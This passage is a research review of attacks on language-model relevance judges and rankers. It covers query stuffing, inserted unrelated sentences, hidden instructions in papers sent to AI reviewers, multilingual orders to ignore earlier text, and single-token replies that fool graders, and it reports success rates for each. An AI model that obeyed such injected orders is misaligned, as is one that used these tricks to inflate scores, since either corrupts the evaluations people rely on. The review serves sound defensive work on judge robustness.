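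Repeating the query had no consistent effect on the judges, but it did mislead the search models in the same study, which included five retrievers (models that find candidate passages) and four rerankers (models that reorder them). An unrelated passage with three copies of the query at the start ranked first in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. So a stuffed passage has a fair chance of getting into the results that a judge has to label.

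### Queries that make a claim

Tamber and Lin also tried query injection on five collections from other fields, using only Llama-3.1 as the judge to keep costs down. The table shows how often Llama-3.1 gave a passage a 2 or a 3 when they inserted the query once at the start.

| Collection | Queries | Random passage | Scrambled passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 2019 | Web searches | 0.5% | 0.5% |
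| TREC DL 2020 | Web searches | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| TREC-COVID | Questions about the pandemic | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| NFCorpus | Health and nutrition topics | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Climate-FEVER | Claims about the climate | 15.9% | 34.7% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 25.3% | 40.2% |

The two collections with high rates are the only ones whose queries are statements to be verified, and Tamber and Lin suggest that this may be the reason. Unlike a question, which adds no answer to a passage, a claim adds the same statement that the searcher wants to check. If somebody inserts "cooked lentils spoil within two days" into the passage about the harbour tram, the passage now contains a statement about lentils. A judge that does not account for where the statement came from could take it as support for the claim.

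The correct label is also less certain here than in the other keyword tests. A strict assessor would still reject the passage, because repeating a claim is not evidence for it, but a more literal assessor might argue that the passage addresses the query. The collections also differ in subject and style, as well as in the form of their queries. Rerunning the test with the same claims rewritten as questions would show how much the form matters, but Tamber and Lin do not report doing this. Even so, the results are a warning for anyone who uses a small model to judge sources for fact-checking.

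### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

The experiments so far added text that contained the query's words but no answer. To separate the effect of the words from that of an answer, Yu and colleagues also added an answer that avoids the query's words. They took passages from TREC DL 2019 and 2020 that both the assessor and the model had rejected, and added one sentence to the start of each. The judges were the four small open models whose overrating they had measured on unaltered passages, again with variations on UMBRELA's prompt.

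Their example is the query "do goldfish grow".

| Added sentence | Contains an answer | Contains the query's words | Goldfish example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Yes | No | "These orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives |
| Words only | No | Yes, separately | The terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together to illustrate word grouping |
| Query only | No | Yes, as a whole | do goldfish grow |

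Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the answers, and the researchers checked each one by hand. The words-only sentence followed a fixed template, so only the keywords changed between queries.

Most models gave passages with the answer-only sentence a 1 or a 2 and seldom a 3. The words-only sentence also raised labels, but its effect varied by model. Gemma-3-4B labeled passages with this sentence much like those with a real answer, while Qwen-3-8B still gave most of them a 0. The bare query had the strongest effect. Gemma labeled most passages containing it perfectly relevant, although it had fairly little effect on Mistral-7B and Qwen.

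Gemma tended to rate a passage higher for repeating the question than for answering it. This is probably the clearest evidence that a judge can score matching words above content, because both versions started from passages the model had rejected.

Yu and colleagues are less convincing when they interpret the modest labels for the answer-only sentence as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. An answer followed by an irrelevant passage fits grade 2, so only labels below 2 are errors. The goldfish sentence is also hard to understand for reasons unrelated to word matching. It avoids the word "goldfish" by using a technical name for the carp family, which many human readers would not connect with goldfish.

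The conclusion that the whole query can override a model's judgment "in most cases" also seems too strong, because two of the four models largely resisted it. The words-only sentence may understate the effect of keywords, because its wording makes it fairly clear that the words are there as an example, and a real keyword stuffer would leave out that clue.

### Why the results differ

Alaofi and colleagues found that inserted query words misled most of their models at least somewhat, and Yu and colleagues found one model that was extremely susceptible. Tamber and Lin found the effect nearly negligible. The studies differ in many small ways, such as where they insert the words and how long the passages are, but four differences look large enough to explain the conflict: the model, the prompt, how close the original passage is to the topic, and the scoring.

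Much of the conflict disappears when the results are compared on the same model. GPT-4o is the only model that both Alaofi's and Tamber's teams tested, though in different versions, and both found that it resisted query words in unrelated text. The 26% figure comes from GPT-4, which Tamber and Lin did not test. Models can also differ widely under the same conditions. On random strings with the same three prompts, the nine models' averages ranged from 0 to 0.79. Yu's four models ranged from Gemma, which the bare query usually misled, to Qwen, which it usually did not.

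The prompt cannot explain why Tamber and Lin's rates were so low. They used the basic prompt, which was the worst of the three for GPT-4 on random words, so if anything it should have raised their rates. The difference in prompts might explain part of the gap between their results and Yu's, since UMBRELA's prompt is longer and asks about the searcher's intent. But neither team tried the other's prompt, and they also used different models.

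Closeness to the topic matters a good deal for some models. The rejected passages of Alaofi and colleagues had each reached the top ten of a search system. GPT-4o made some errors on these passages and none on random words, but random words are nonsense as well as off topic, so either difference could explain the result. Tamber and Lin used ordinary prose drawn at random from a collection of millions of passages, nearly all of them unrelated to the query. GPT-4o was hardly ever misled into scoring those as high as 2, so closeness to the topic is the more likely explanation.

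Another of Tamber and Lin's experiments supports this. When they put the query at the start of passages that GPT-4o had labelled 2, 46% rose to 3 and about 6% fell below 2. None of the random passages with the query at the start reached 2. The passages labelled 2 already contained some sort of answer, so the query may have worked like a heading that made the answer easier to find, and the experiment doesn't test whether GPT-4o is easily fooled. Still, GPT-4o clearly responds to query words when the rest of the passage has some relevance to the query.

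The Wikipedia data from Saha and colleagues show a similar pattern without any inserted text. For the 2009 queries, the share of non-relevant articles that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted fell from 70% in the top 100 to 58% at ranks 400 to 500 and 52% at ranks 700 to 800. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer errors, but its rate also fell, from 19% to 13% and then 10%. Articles further down the ranking have less in common with the query in both subject and wording, so the drop could come from either or both. However, the same Llama model nearly always rejected a random web passage with the entire query pasted into it. The prompts and documents were different, but the gap is so wide that literal query words can hardly be the main cause of the model's errors on real documents.

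Differences in scoring explain another part of the conflict. Tamber and Lin's measures, S@3 and S@2+, ignore a rise from 0 to 1, whereas mean absolute error counts it. With the basic prompt and the whole query inserted, GPT-4 mislabelled 32% of the rejected passages by Alaofi and colleagues' standard, but only 6% by the S@2+ standard. For passages of random words, the rate falls only from 30% to 26%, because almost all of those errors were labels of 3. Scoring can therefore hide most of the effect on passages close to the topic, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's errors on random words.

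S@2+ could also miss GPT-4o's errors on rejected passages. With an average label of 0.16, S@2+ would be zero if every error was a 1 and at most 8% if every error was a 2. LLaMA3 8B's average of 0.27 on random words containing the whole query looks much worse than the results for Llama-3.1 8B, but most of its errors may also have been labels of 1. Alaofi and colleagues published the full distribution of labels only for GPT-4, so readers can't check this from their paper.

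The most likely explanation is therefore that Tamber and Lin tested fairly resistant models on unrelated passages, and used a measure that leaves out the mildest errors. Their finding holds for those conditions, but it does not show that GPT-4o ignores query words in general, or that other models handle unrelated text equally well. The most useful follow-up would be to give the same two judges on-topic passages that contain no answer, and to report how many passages received each of the four labels.

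### Models from 2025 and 2026

In the newest published test, from July 2026, Vo and colleagues inserted English query phrases into passages from TREC DL 2022 and had two open-weight models from 2025 judge them. The share of passages that the model graded too high rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. The paper is inconsistent about the rates without insertion, which its text gives as 19% and 23%. If those figures are correct, the increases are 8 and 15 percentage points instead of 5 and 12. Query phrases in other languages had broadly similar effects.

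These rates include passages that the models would have overrated anyway, so they are not comparable with the share of misled passages in a gullibility test. But they show that query injection still affected models released in 2025, and that the effect again varied by model.

No one appears to have published a keyword test on a frontier model released in 2026. *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) added an analysis of system rankings to the original study but used the same nine models from 2023 and 2024.

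GPT-4o already ignored queries inserted into random text in 2024, so the best current models are unlikely to be misled by them. However, GPT-4o still made errors on passages close to the topic. Newer models may well do better on these, but in the 2024 results the larger LLaMA3 model was easier to mislead than the smaller one, which is a reason to test for this improvement before relying on it.

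## Experiments that add unrelated text to relevant passages or rewrite them

Sentence injection adds unrelated text to a passage that already answers the query, whereas keyword stuffing adds query words to a passage that doesn't. GPT-4o hardly ever gave a high label to unrelated text containing query words, but it did so for most passages that mixed an answer with unrelated text. How many of these high labels are wrong depends on how one interprets the relevance scale.

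### One random sentence in a relevant passage

Tamber and Lin used the same two judges, prompt and queries as in their keyword tests. For each query, they inserted a random sentence from MS MARCO into the passages that the judge had scored highest. The sentence had to contain at least five words, including a verb and a noun, so that it made a complete statement about something else. Passages in this collection average 58 words, or three to four sentences, so the added sentence makes up roughly a fifth of the altered text.

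With the sentence at the start, GPT-4o gave 53.2% of the passages a 3 (S@3) and 97.9% a 2 or a 3 (S@2+). For every variation tested, the table shows how often each judge gave a 2, calculated as S@2+ minus S@3. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Added text and base passage | GPT-4o: 3 | GPT-4o: 2 | GPT-4o: 0 or 1 | Llama-3.1 8B: 3 | Llama-3.1 8B: 2 | Llama-3.1 8B: 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
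| One random sentence at the start | 53% | 45% | 2% | 23% | 37% | 41% |
| One random sentence in the middle | 32% | 63% | 5% | 25% | 46% | 29% |
| One random sentence at the end | 31% | 66% | 4% | 18% | 42% | 40% |
| Two random sentences at the start | 56% | 43% | 1% | 13% | 48% | 38% |
| One hateful sentence at the start | 41% | 55% | 4% | 27% | 33% | 41% |
| One random sentence of similar length to the hateful ones | 63% | 36% | 1% | 28% | 35% | 37% |
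| One random sentence, 50-word passage by GPT-4o | 93% | 7% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 5% |
| One random sentence, 100-word passage by GPT-4o | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| One random sentence, 200-word passage by GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | 23% | 73% | 4% |

Tamber and Lin do not report how the judges labelled the same passages before the insertion. A query with few good passages may have contributed some that already had a grade of 2, so the results do not show how often the extra sentence lowered a passage's grade.

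### Whether a high label is a mistake

Under a literal reading of the scale, these passages should get a 2, because a 3 requires a passage "dedicated to the query", while a 2 allows for an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information". By that standard, 97.9% overstates the failure rate. GPT-4o correctly gave 45% of the passages a 2 and rated 2% too low, but it rated a large share, 53%, one grade too high.

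Even a 3 is sometimes defensible, though. The word "hidden" suggests that the reader has to search for the answer, and one unrelated sentence before a clear answer hardly hides it. Web passages often include bits of menus or captions, so an assessor who took "dedicated" literally would seldom give a 3. Without human labels for the altered passages, nobody knows how strict NIST's assessors would have been.

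*Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) defines grades differently for whole documents. A document gets a 2 if it provides substantial information on the query, and the definition does not mention extraneous material. An unrelated paragraph that lowers a passage's grade by one might therefore not change the grade of a full web page, so these results should not be applied to document-level labels.

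The wording also affects the comparison between the judges. Tamber and Lin conclude that GPT-4o is often more vulnerable to sentence injection than the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B. Llama did give fewer 3s, but it also gave about 40% of the passages a 0 or a 1 when the sentence came first, even though these were the passages it had scored highest. S@2+ counts such labels as resistance to the attack. If the passages did contain an answer, these labels are errors, and an evaluator who uses binary labels would lose relevant passages because of them. Some passages may not have contained an answer, since Llama chose them and it makes many mistakes on unaltered text. On the strict reading of the scale, neither judge did well. Llama gave the right label to 37% of the passages and GPT-4o to 45%.

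### Position, repetition and hateful content

GPT-4o gave a score of 3 much more often when the unrelated sentence came first than when it came in the middle or at the end. Tamber and Lin did not expect this. It may be because MS MARCO passages are extracts from longer pages, so an opening sentence left over from the previous topic may look normal.

The four rerankers in the same study showed the opposite pattern, keeping the altered passage in the top five in 42% to 74% of cases when the sentence came first and in 88% to 97% when it came last. A spammer who puts the message at the end therefore loses little in the ranking but gets fewer 3s from GPT-4o. The drop in GPT-4o's scores disappears in binary scoring, because 96% of those passages still received a 2 or a 3.

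Adding a second random sentence raised the share of passages GPT-4o rated 3 from 53.2% to 55.7%. The increase, which Tamber and Lin call counterintuitive, amounts to about 12 of 485 passages and could easily be chance. It is more surprising that the share did not fall, since unrelated text now made up more than a third of a typical passage. Llama's share fell from 23% to 13%.

To test the effect of hateful content, the researchers used sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements, that a person or a classifier had marked as toxic. They compared these with random sentences of similar length. GPT-4o labeled 41% of passages with a hateful sentence as 3, compared with 63% of those with a random one. Llama's labels barely differed between the two. GPT-4o also gave more 3s when the random sentences were matched for length than when they were not (63% against 53%), which suggests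 that its label depends partly on the length of the added sentence.

Some of the drop for hateful text came from Microsoft's Azure service rather than from GPT-4o. Tamber and Lin ran the model through Azure, which blocked some requests as hateful, and they recorded a 0 for each blocked request. In the test with one sentence at the start, this can explain at most 4 percentage points of the 22-point drop, because only 4% of the passages got a label below 2. Blocking may have had a larger effect in other tests, since averaged over all positions and numbers of sentences, 77% to 78% of passages with hateful text received a 2 or a 3, compared with 95% to 97% of those with random text.

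Tamber and Lin argue that judges should penalise hateful material. Most searchers would probably agree, but none of the four grades mentions harm. A judge that gives a 2 to a good answer with a hateful sentence beside it has followed its instructions, and an evaluator who wants a 0 in such cases has to say so in the instructions.

### Passages written by GPT-4o

Tamber and Lin had GPT-4o write perfectly relevant passages of about 50, 100 and 200 words for each query, so that the base passages did not depend on each model's own ranking. They put one random sentence in front of each passage. GPT-4o then rated 93.0% of the 50-word passages, 98.6% of the 100-word passages and 100% of the 200-word passages as 3.

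The researchers suggest that generated passages are more coherent than web extracts, and that the added sentence takes up a smaller share of a longer passage. The share cannot explain much of the gap between generated and web passages. A sentence of average length makes up about a quarter of a 50-word generated passage, slightly more than in a typical MS MARCO passage, yet the rate of 3s was 93% for these generated passages and 53% for the web passages. Coherence may be the reason. The starting labels may also have differed, since GPT-4o wrote the generated passages specifically to deserve a 3. It may also rate its own writing higher, although Yu and colleagues cite earlier research that found no general bias of this kind among model judges.

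The 100% for 200-word passages is probably the easiest result to defend, even though it looks like the worst. The stray sentence is only about 8% of the text, and many human assessors would presumably overlook it. The 93% for 50-word passages is more troubling, because the unrelated part is easy to notice.

Llama gave a 2 to nearly all of the 50-word and 100-word passages and almost never a 3. These scores follow the scale if "dedicated" is taken literally. However, Llama may have given the same passages a 2 without the extra sentence, and the experiment lacks the baseline needed to check this.

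### What the label should measure

The scale uses one number for both whether the passage contains an answer and how much of the passage is about the query. The two usually go together, but sentence injection reduces the share of relevant text without removing the answer. A searcher who wants to know how long cooked lentils keep can get the answer from a passage that also mentions the harbour tram. The search engine's operator may still object, because an advertiser could use the same method to get a message into the results. If the judge gives a 2, the evaluator cannot tell whether the passage has a vague answer or a clear answer surrounded by spam.

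INEX, the campaign behind the Wikipedia data that Saha and colleagues used, graded exhaustivity, or how fully a text treats the topic, separately from specificity, which Pehcevski and Piwowarski (2007), in *Specificity*, define as the extent to which a part of a document focuses on the topic. Its assessors judged parts of structured documents, where a whole article might contain the answer in one paragraph. From 2005, they highlighted the relevant text, and software calculated specificity as the highlighted share, from 0 to 1. If an assessor highlights only the lentil sentence in "Cooked lentils keep for three to five days in the fridge. The harbour tram opened in 1903", specificity is about 0.64. Adding more sentences about the tram would lower specificity but leave the exhaustivity grade unchanged.

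In 2002, INEX asked assessors to grade coverage directly, but they took the grade "too small" to refer to the amount of text instead of its focus. Assessors agreed with each other more after INEX replaced direct grading with highlighting. *Specificity* thus supports asking assessors to mark the relevant text instead of giving a second grade.

Two labels may also overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Users and Assessors in the Context of INEX* reports that grades for the two dimensions were correlated, and that assessors and users agreed most on highly relevant and non-relevant texts. A passage that combines an answer with unrelated material falls between these extremes, so people would probably disagree about it as well.

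The prompt for the TREC 2025 RAG track still uses a single score but specifies how many grades to deduct for irrelevant material. A deduction may not be right for every use of the labels, but this prompt states what the evaluator wants, which the basic prompt only implies through the words "dedicated" and "hidden".

### The query at the top of a partly relevant passage

Site owners who want more visitors usually start with a page that partly answers the query and add a heading that repeats what people search for. The closest test of this is Tamber and Lin's, which added the query to passages that GPT-4o had labelled 2. The addition raised the label to 3 for 46% of the passages and lowered it for about 6%.

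The labels of these passages could rise or fall, whereas those of the rejected passages in the gullibility tests could only rise. About seven times as many rose as fell, so the query itself probably pushed the labels up, although this test also lacks a control with an unrelated question. If any small edit could unsettle a borderline label, more labels might be expected to fall than to rise, because GPT-4o gives far more 1s than 3s. With UMBRELA's prompt, it gave about four times as many 1s as 3s to the TREC DL 2019 and 2020 passages, according to *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025).

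The higher label could be fair if the passage already had a complete answer and the added query made it easier to spot, as a heading would. If the answer was only partial, the label should stay at 2 because the query adds no information. Tamber and Lin do not separate these cases. They describe drops below 2 as undesirable, which is right in both cases because the passage still contains the same answer as before.

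GPT-4o gave a 3 to 46% of these second-best passages and to 53% of its highest-scoring passages when they had an unrelated sentence in front. An evaluator who sees only a score of 3 could not tell which kind of passage received it.

Adding the query as a heading also raises a passage's rank in search models. It moved 54.6% of passages that had ranked fifth to first place with the retriever BGE-large, and 71.1% with the reranker MonoT5-large. A judge that responds to the heading in the same way may therefore confirm the new ranking instead of showing that it is wrong. Binary labels avoid most of this problem.

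### Shorter, longer, active and passive versions

Rewriting a passage can change its relevance label even when no unrelated text is added. Yu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash produce four versions of each passage: a summary, an expansion, one in the active voice and one in the passive. They suspected that models might favour the passive because it is common in scientific writing, and they knew of earlier findings that models prefer longer answers. They discarded any version that Gemini judged to have changed the original meaning.

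The four small open models from their other experiments then judged the rewrites. For each query, the researchers sampled up to 20 passages from each grade a model had given and compared the model's label for each rewrite with its label for the original. The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects on the labels. Summaries consistently received lower labels than the originals. Expansions raised low labels but sometimes lowered high ones.

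Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against short passages even when the meaning is the same. The summaries are reasonable evidence for this, but a summary of an already short passage has to leave something out. Gemini checked the general meaning, so a summary could pass while omitting the one detail that answered the query, and the lower label would then be correct.

The results for expansion are harder to interpret. A passage labelled 0 can only rise and one labelled 3 can only fall, so any rewrite that changes the labels will produce some of the reported pattern. The scale's definitions may also contribute. Extra explanation can clarify how a weak passage relates to the query, but it can bury the answer in a strong passage, which the scale treats as a reason to give a 2.

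Mohtadi and colleagues provide a partial check with a stronger judge. GPT-4o summarised passages to at most about 80 or 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) without seeing the query. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B then judged both the summaries and the full texts with UMBRELA's prompt. Summarising hardly shortened the TREC DL passages, which were already short, so the most informative data come from the TREC 2024 RAG track, whose passages averaged about 363 tokens.

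On those longer passages, GPT-4o's average label was 1.04 for the full text and 1.01 for the 80-token summary, calculated from the published shares of each grade. The share of 0s rose from 21% to 26%, and most of that increase was offset by a drop in 1s. The share of 3s also rose, from 3% to 5%. Agreement with the human assessors, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.493 in both cases. Some labels could have risen and others fallen without changing the averages much, but the stable agreement makes it less likely that many did. GPT-4o therefore seems to have little bias against short passages as such.

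Llama was less stable. It gave fewer 3s to summaries than to full texts in all three collections and at both lengths, which fits the losses that Yu and colleagues found, but its other labels varied erratically. On TREC DL 2020, it gave a 0 to 54% of the full passages, 30% of the 80-token summaries and 63% of the 120-token ones. The two sets of summaries were almost the same length in tokens, so length can hardly explain the difference.

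## Experiments with text addressed to the judge

A message to the judge can be an order or a plain claim of relevance. Researchers have tested both forms, and the two main studies disagree about whether such messages are more dangerous than keyword stuffing.

### A claim of relevance before the passage

Alaofi and colleagues put one sentence that repeated the definition of grade 3 in front of each random string and rejected passage from their keyword tests. The sentence was a claim that contained no instructions for the model and did not mention what the query was about.

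On the random strings, four of the five larger models (Claude-3 Opus, LLaMA3 70B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) had an average label of 0 across the three prompts, so none of the strings misled them. The fifth, Command-R+, did badly. Inserting the whole query into the same strings had misled all of these models except GPT-4o. On the rejected passages, the four models made some errors, but fewer than with query words.

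The claim shares no words with the query, so it does not help with a judge that relies on matching words. It is also plainly false when the rest of the text is nonsense. Its position may also have mattered, since the claim always came first while the query words were inserted at random places.

The smaller models are harder to assess. About half of Claude-3 Haiku's answers for the random strings contained no usable label, compared with 20% in the keyword tests. Agreement with human assessors predicted a model's resistance less well than in the keyword tests. The correlation between Cohen's kappa and the average error was −0.58, so differences in kappa account for only about a third of the variation in error.

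Alaofi and colleagues conclude that models are less susceptible to instructions than to keyword stuffing. This fits their data, but they tested only one sentence, and it was not an instruction in the ordinary sense.

### Instructions and query phrases in eight languages

A test that Vo and colleagues published in July 2026 suggests the opposite. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B judged passages using UMBRELA's prompt and another that asks the model to rate a passage on several criteria. The researchers inserted either a query phrase or an instruction inspired by a Kaggle contest into the passages. They do not print the instructions, but their example of the general type is an order to ignore what came before.

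The experiments used both kinds of text in eight languages, chosen to cover different scripts, writing directions and amounts of available training text. The table shows the false positive rate for each.

| Language of the added text | GPT-OSS-20B: query phrase | GPT-OSS-20B: instruction | Qwen3-32B: query phrase | Qwen3-32B: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
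| Arabic | 28% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Irish | 25% | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |

English instructions had by far the largest effect on GPT-OSS, and they also reduced its misses from 3% to 0%. The 69% false positive rate may be closer to complete failure than it appears. Vo and colleagues define a false positive as an overestimate but do not specify whether the rate is a share of all passages. If it is, it cannot reach 100%, because a judge cannot overrate a passage that deserves the top label. In Alaofi's study, 27% of the DL 2022 passages were relevant. With binary labels and a similar share of relevant passages, the maximum would be about 73%, so a rate of 69% would mean that GPT-OSS accepted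 nearly every non-relevant passage.

The paper's text gives lower baselines than its table, 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen. The difference matters little for English instructions, whose effect is 47 and 28 percentage points by the table and 50 and 31 by the text, but it can reverse the direction of the smallest effects. Irish instructions left GPT-OSS at 21%, which is a decrease from the table's baseline and an increase from the text's. The paper states that injections consistently raised false positives in every language, but in its table the Irish and Swahili instructions lowered the rate for GPT-OSS and the Thai ones left it unchanged. The table also doesn't separate the two judging prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the models were easier to mislead with one of them.

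Query phrases had a similar effect in every language, with a range of only 6 points for GPT-OSS and 8 for Qwen. Arabic and Thai phrases share no words with an English query, so the models can't have been matching strings of letters and presumably recognised the meaning. Confusion caused by foreign text alone is probably not the explanation, because Swahili instructions did not raise GPT-OSS's false positives, while Swahili query phrases raised them slightly. The instructions are only a partial control, however, and Vo and colleagues did not insert unrelated foreign phrases to rule this explanation out.

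Vo and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance on the labels for query phrases and found statistically significant effects of language, model and their interaction. But with nearly 175,000 labels, even tiny differences are significant. According to the published sums of squares, language accounts for about 0.1% of the variation and its interaction with model for 1.6%. The degrees of freedom correspond to three models and eleven language conditions, more than the paper describes.

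The language of an instruction mattered far more. Depending on the language, GPT-OSS was misled 18% to 69% of the time and Qwen 31% to 62%. Russian instructions misled Qwen more often than English ones. Instructions in Irish and Swahili, which have the least training text of the eight languages, had the least effect on both models, perhaps because a model is less able to follow instructions in a language it understands poorly.

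### Why the two studies disagree

In Alaofi's study, query words misled the judges more than the message addressed to them did, but in Vo's study, English instructions misled the judges far more than English query phrases did. Even in Vo's study, however, query phrases led GPT-OSS to more false positives than instructions did in five of the eight languages.

The difference in passages explains little of this gap. Vo and colleagues used an ordinary mix, including borderline passages that are easy to overrate, whereas Alaofi and colleagues used only nonsense and passages that the judge had already rejected. But Vo and colleagues tested query phrases and instructions on the same mix of passages, and in English the query phrases raised GPT-OSS's rate by 5 points while the instructions raised it by 47. Something about the instructions, or how these models respond to them, must account for the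 gap.

The remaining explanations are the wording and the models. A judge can check a claim that the passage is relevant and find it false, but a command is neither true nor false, and models trained to follow instructions may act on it wherever it appears in the input. The two studies also used entirely different models. Alaofi's are from 2023 and 2024 and Vo's are from 2025, and the failure of Command-R+ shows that even a bare claim can mislead some models. Testing the same judge with both a claim and a command would help separate the two explanations, but no one appears to have done this for relevance.

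Vo and colleagues still regard query phrases as the harder problem, since filters that remove instructions tend to leave query phrases in place.

### Other judges that score one text at a time

Language models also grade exam-style answers, review papers and choose between chatbot replies, and there is much more research on misleading them in these roles than in judging search relevance. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and distinguishes pointwise judging, where the model assesses one text, from pairwise and listwise judging, where it compares two or more. A relevance judge is pointwise, so pointwise experiments are the closest comparison.

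The largest recent experiment concerns peer review. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from five companies review 898 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once as submitted and once with a hidden instruction at the top to write only a positive review. The researchers hid the instruction with an altered font, so a human reader sees an ordinary line such as a copyright notice, but software that extracts the text gets the instruction.

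Everything else stayed the same, so any change in the score must come from the hidden order. Among papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10, the order raised a substantial fraction to 8 or above, and the effect varied sharply between model families. A command can therefore raise a score even when there is no competing text for the judge to reject, which agrees with Vo's result for relevance. However, reviewers can reasonably disagree about how good a paper is, while a passage about a tram clearly does not explain how long lentils keep. GPT-OSS's 69% suggests that having such a clear answer does not always make a relevance judge harder to sway.

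Scores can also rise without any message to the judge. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing the scientific content. This succeeded for 75% of papers and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of the field, cites another study in which rewriting alone added 0.45 points. Like keyword stuffing, these revisions exploit what the judge treats as evidence of quality and contain no instructions it could refuse.

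Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges can accept even replies with no content. The judges received a question, a reference answer and a reply, and had to decide whether the reply was correct. Some replies were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were a stock phrase used to introduce a solution. The table shows how often several judges accepted these replies on one of the five test sets, a collection of questions from many subjects.

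| Judge | Average over ten empty replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 70B | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9% | 16% |
| OpenAI o1 | 1% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1% | 4% |

This failure probably does not carry over directly to relevance. GPT-4 gave a 0 to every string of random words before Alaofi and colleagues inserted anything, so it did not accept meaningless text by default. Zhao's judges also received a correct reference answer, and some may have judged that instead of the reply. The results are still a reason to interpret a successful injection carefully, because a judge that accepts a lone colon may accept a reply containing a command for some reason other than the command.

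Research on messages to pointwise judges goes back to 2024. That year, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina and colleagues used a small model to search for short phrases that raise scores for text quality. Phrases of as few as four words also worked on larger models, including Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, which then gave top scores to almost any text. The phrases worked much better when the judge gave each text an absolute score than when it compared two texts. Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues attacked judges that pick the best of several answers, and succeeded 89% to 99% of the time. Both attacks used an automated search to find effective wording, which takes more skill than writing a sentence by hand, and the models they targeted are now old.

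### Rankers and competing candidates

Language models also work as rerankers, often by comparing several passages at once. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rankers on the same TREC DL queries and passages that researchers use for relevance judges. They used two kinds of message from an earlier study: an order to name the altered passage as the most relevant, and an instruction to apply a different criterion that favours this passage.

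In the pairwise version, the model first chose between two unaltered passages. The researchers then added a message to the losing passage and asked again. The table shows how often the model switched to the altered passage on TREC DL 2019 when the message was at the end of the passage.

| Model | Order to choose the passage | New criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 3% |
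| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% |

These rates are much higher than any in the research on relevance judges. A model can also be vulnerable to one kind of message and almost unaffected by another. The two smallest Qwen models in the table nearly always obeyed a direct order but seldom adopted a new criterion, perhaps because applying the criterion takes more understanding. Larger models were usually more vulnerable, although the pattern in the Qwen family was irregular. The Flan-T5 models resisted both messages. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because of their older design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. The Flan-T5 models were also trained differently from the others, so the design may not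 fully explain their resistance.

In a further test, the models reordered the top 100 results from BM25, and the researchers added a message to every candidate that human assessors had graded 0. When the message was an instruction at the end of the passage, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.73 to 0.07, far below the 0.51 that BM25's own ranking scored. This is a worst case, because no single attacker controls every irrelevant page. An instruction to pick one passage may also be less effective when competing passages contain the same instruction.

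Much of this depends on the model seeing several candidates. An order to choose one passage over the others has no clear meaning for a judge that sees only one. A message with a small effect can reverse a close comparison but may leave a passage's grade at 0. In a ranker, raising one passage also moves others down. A relevance judge labels each passage in a separate call, so a message in one passage cannot change the label of another. Yin and colleagues left out pointwise ranking because the messages they used target comparisons.

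Text that redefines relevance could in principle mislead a judge that sees a single passage, because the new definition applies to one passage as well as to several. Passage length may also matter. The rankers were most vulnerable on a collection whose documents average 50 words and generally less vulnerable on longer documents, perhaps because the message makes up a smaller part of a long text. The MS MARCO passages used in TREC DL are nearly as short. If the same pattern holds for relevance judges, experiments on these passages may overstate the danger for full web pages.

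Raina's 2024 results suggest that models are harder to mislead when they compare texts, while Yin's suggest the opposite. This is probably because the injected texts served different purposes. Raina's phrases made a text seem good in general, which helps most when the judge gives an absolute score, whereas the messages in Yin's study were about winning a comparison. Qwen3-32B is the only model in both Yin's and Vo's studies. In Yin's, an injected command reversed 96% of its choices, and in Vo's, English instructions raised its false positives from 26% to 54%. The two studies used different messages and measures, so these figures cannot be used to determine which task is safer.

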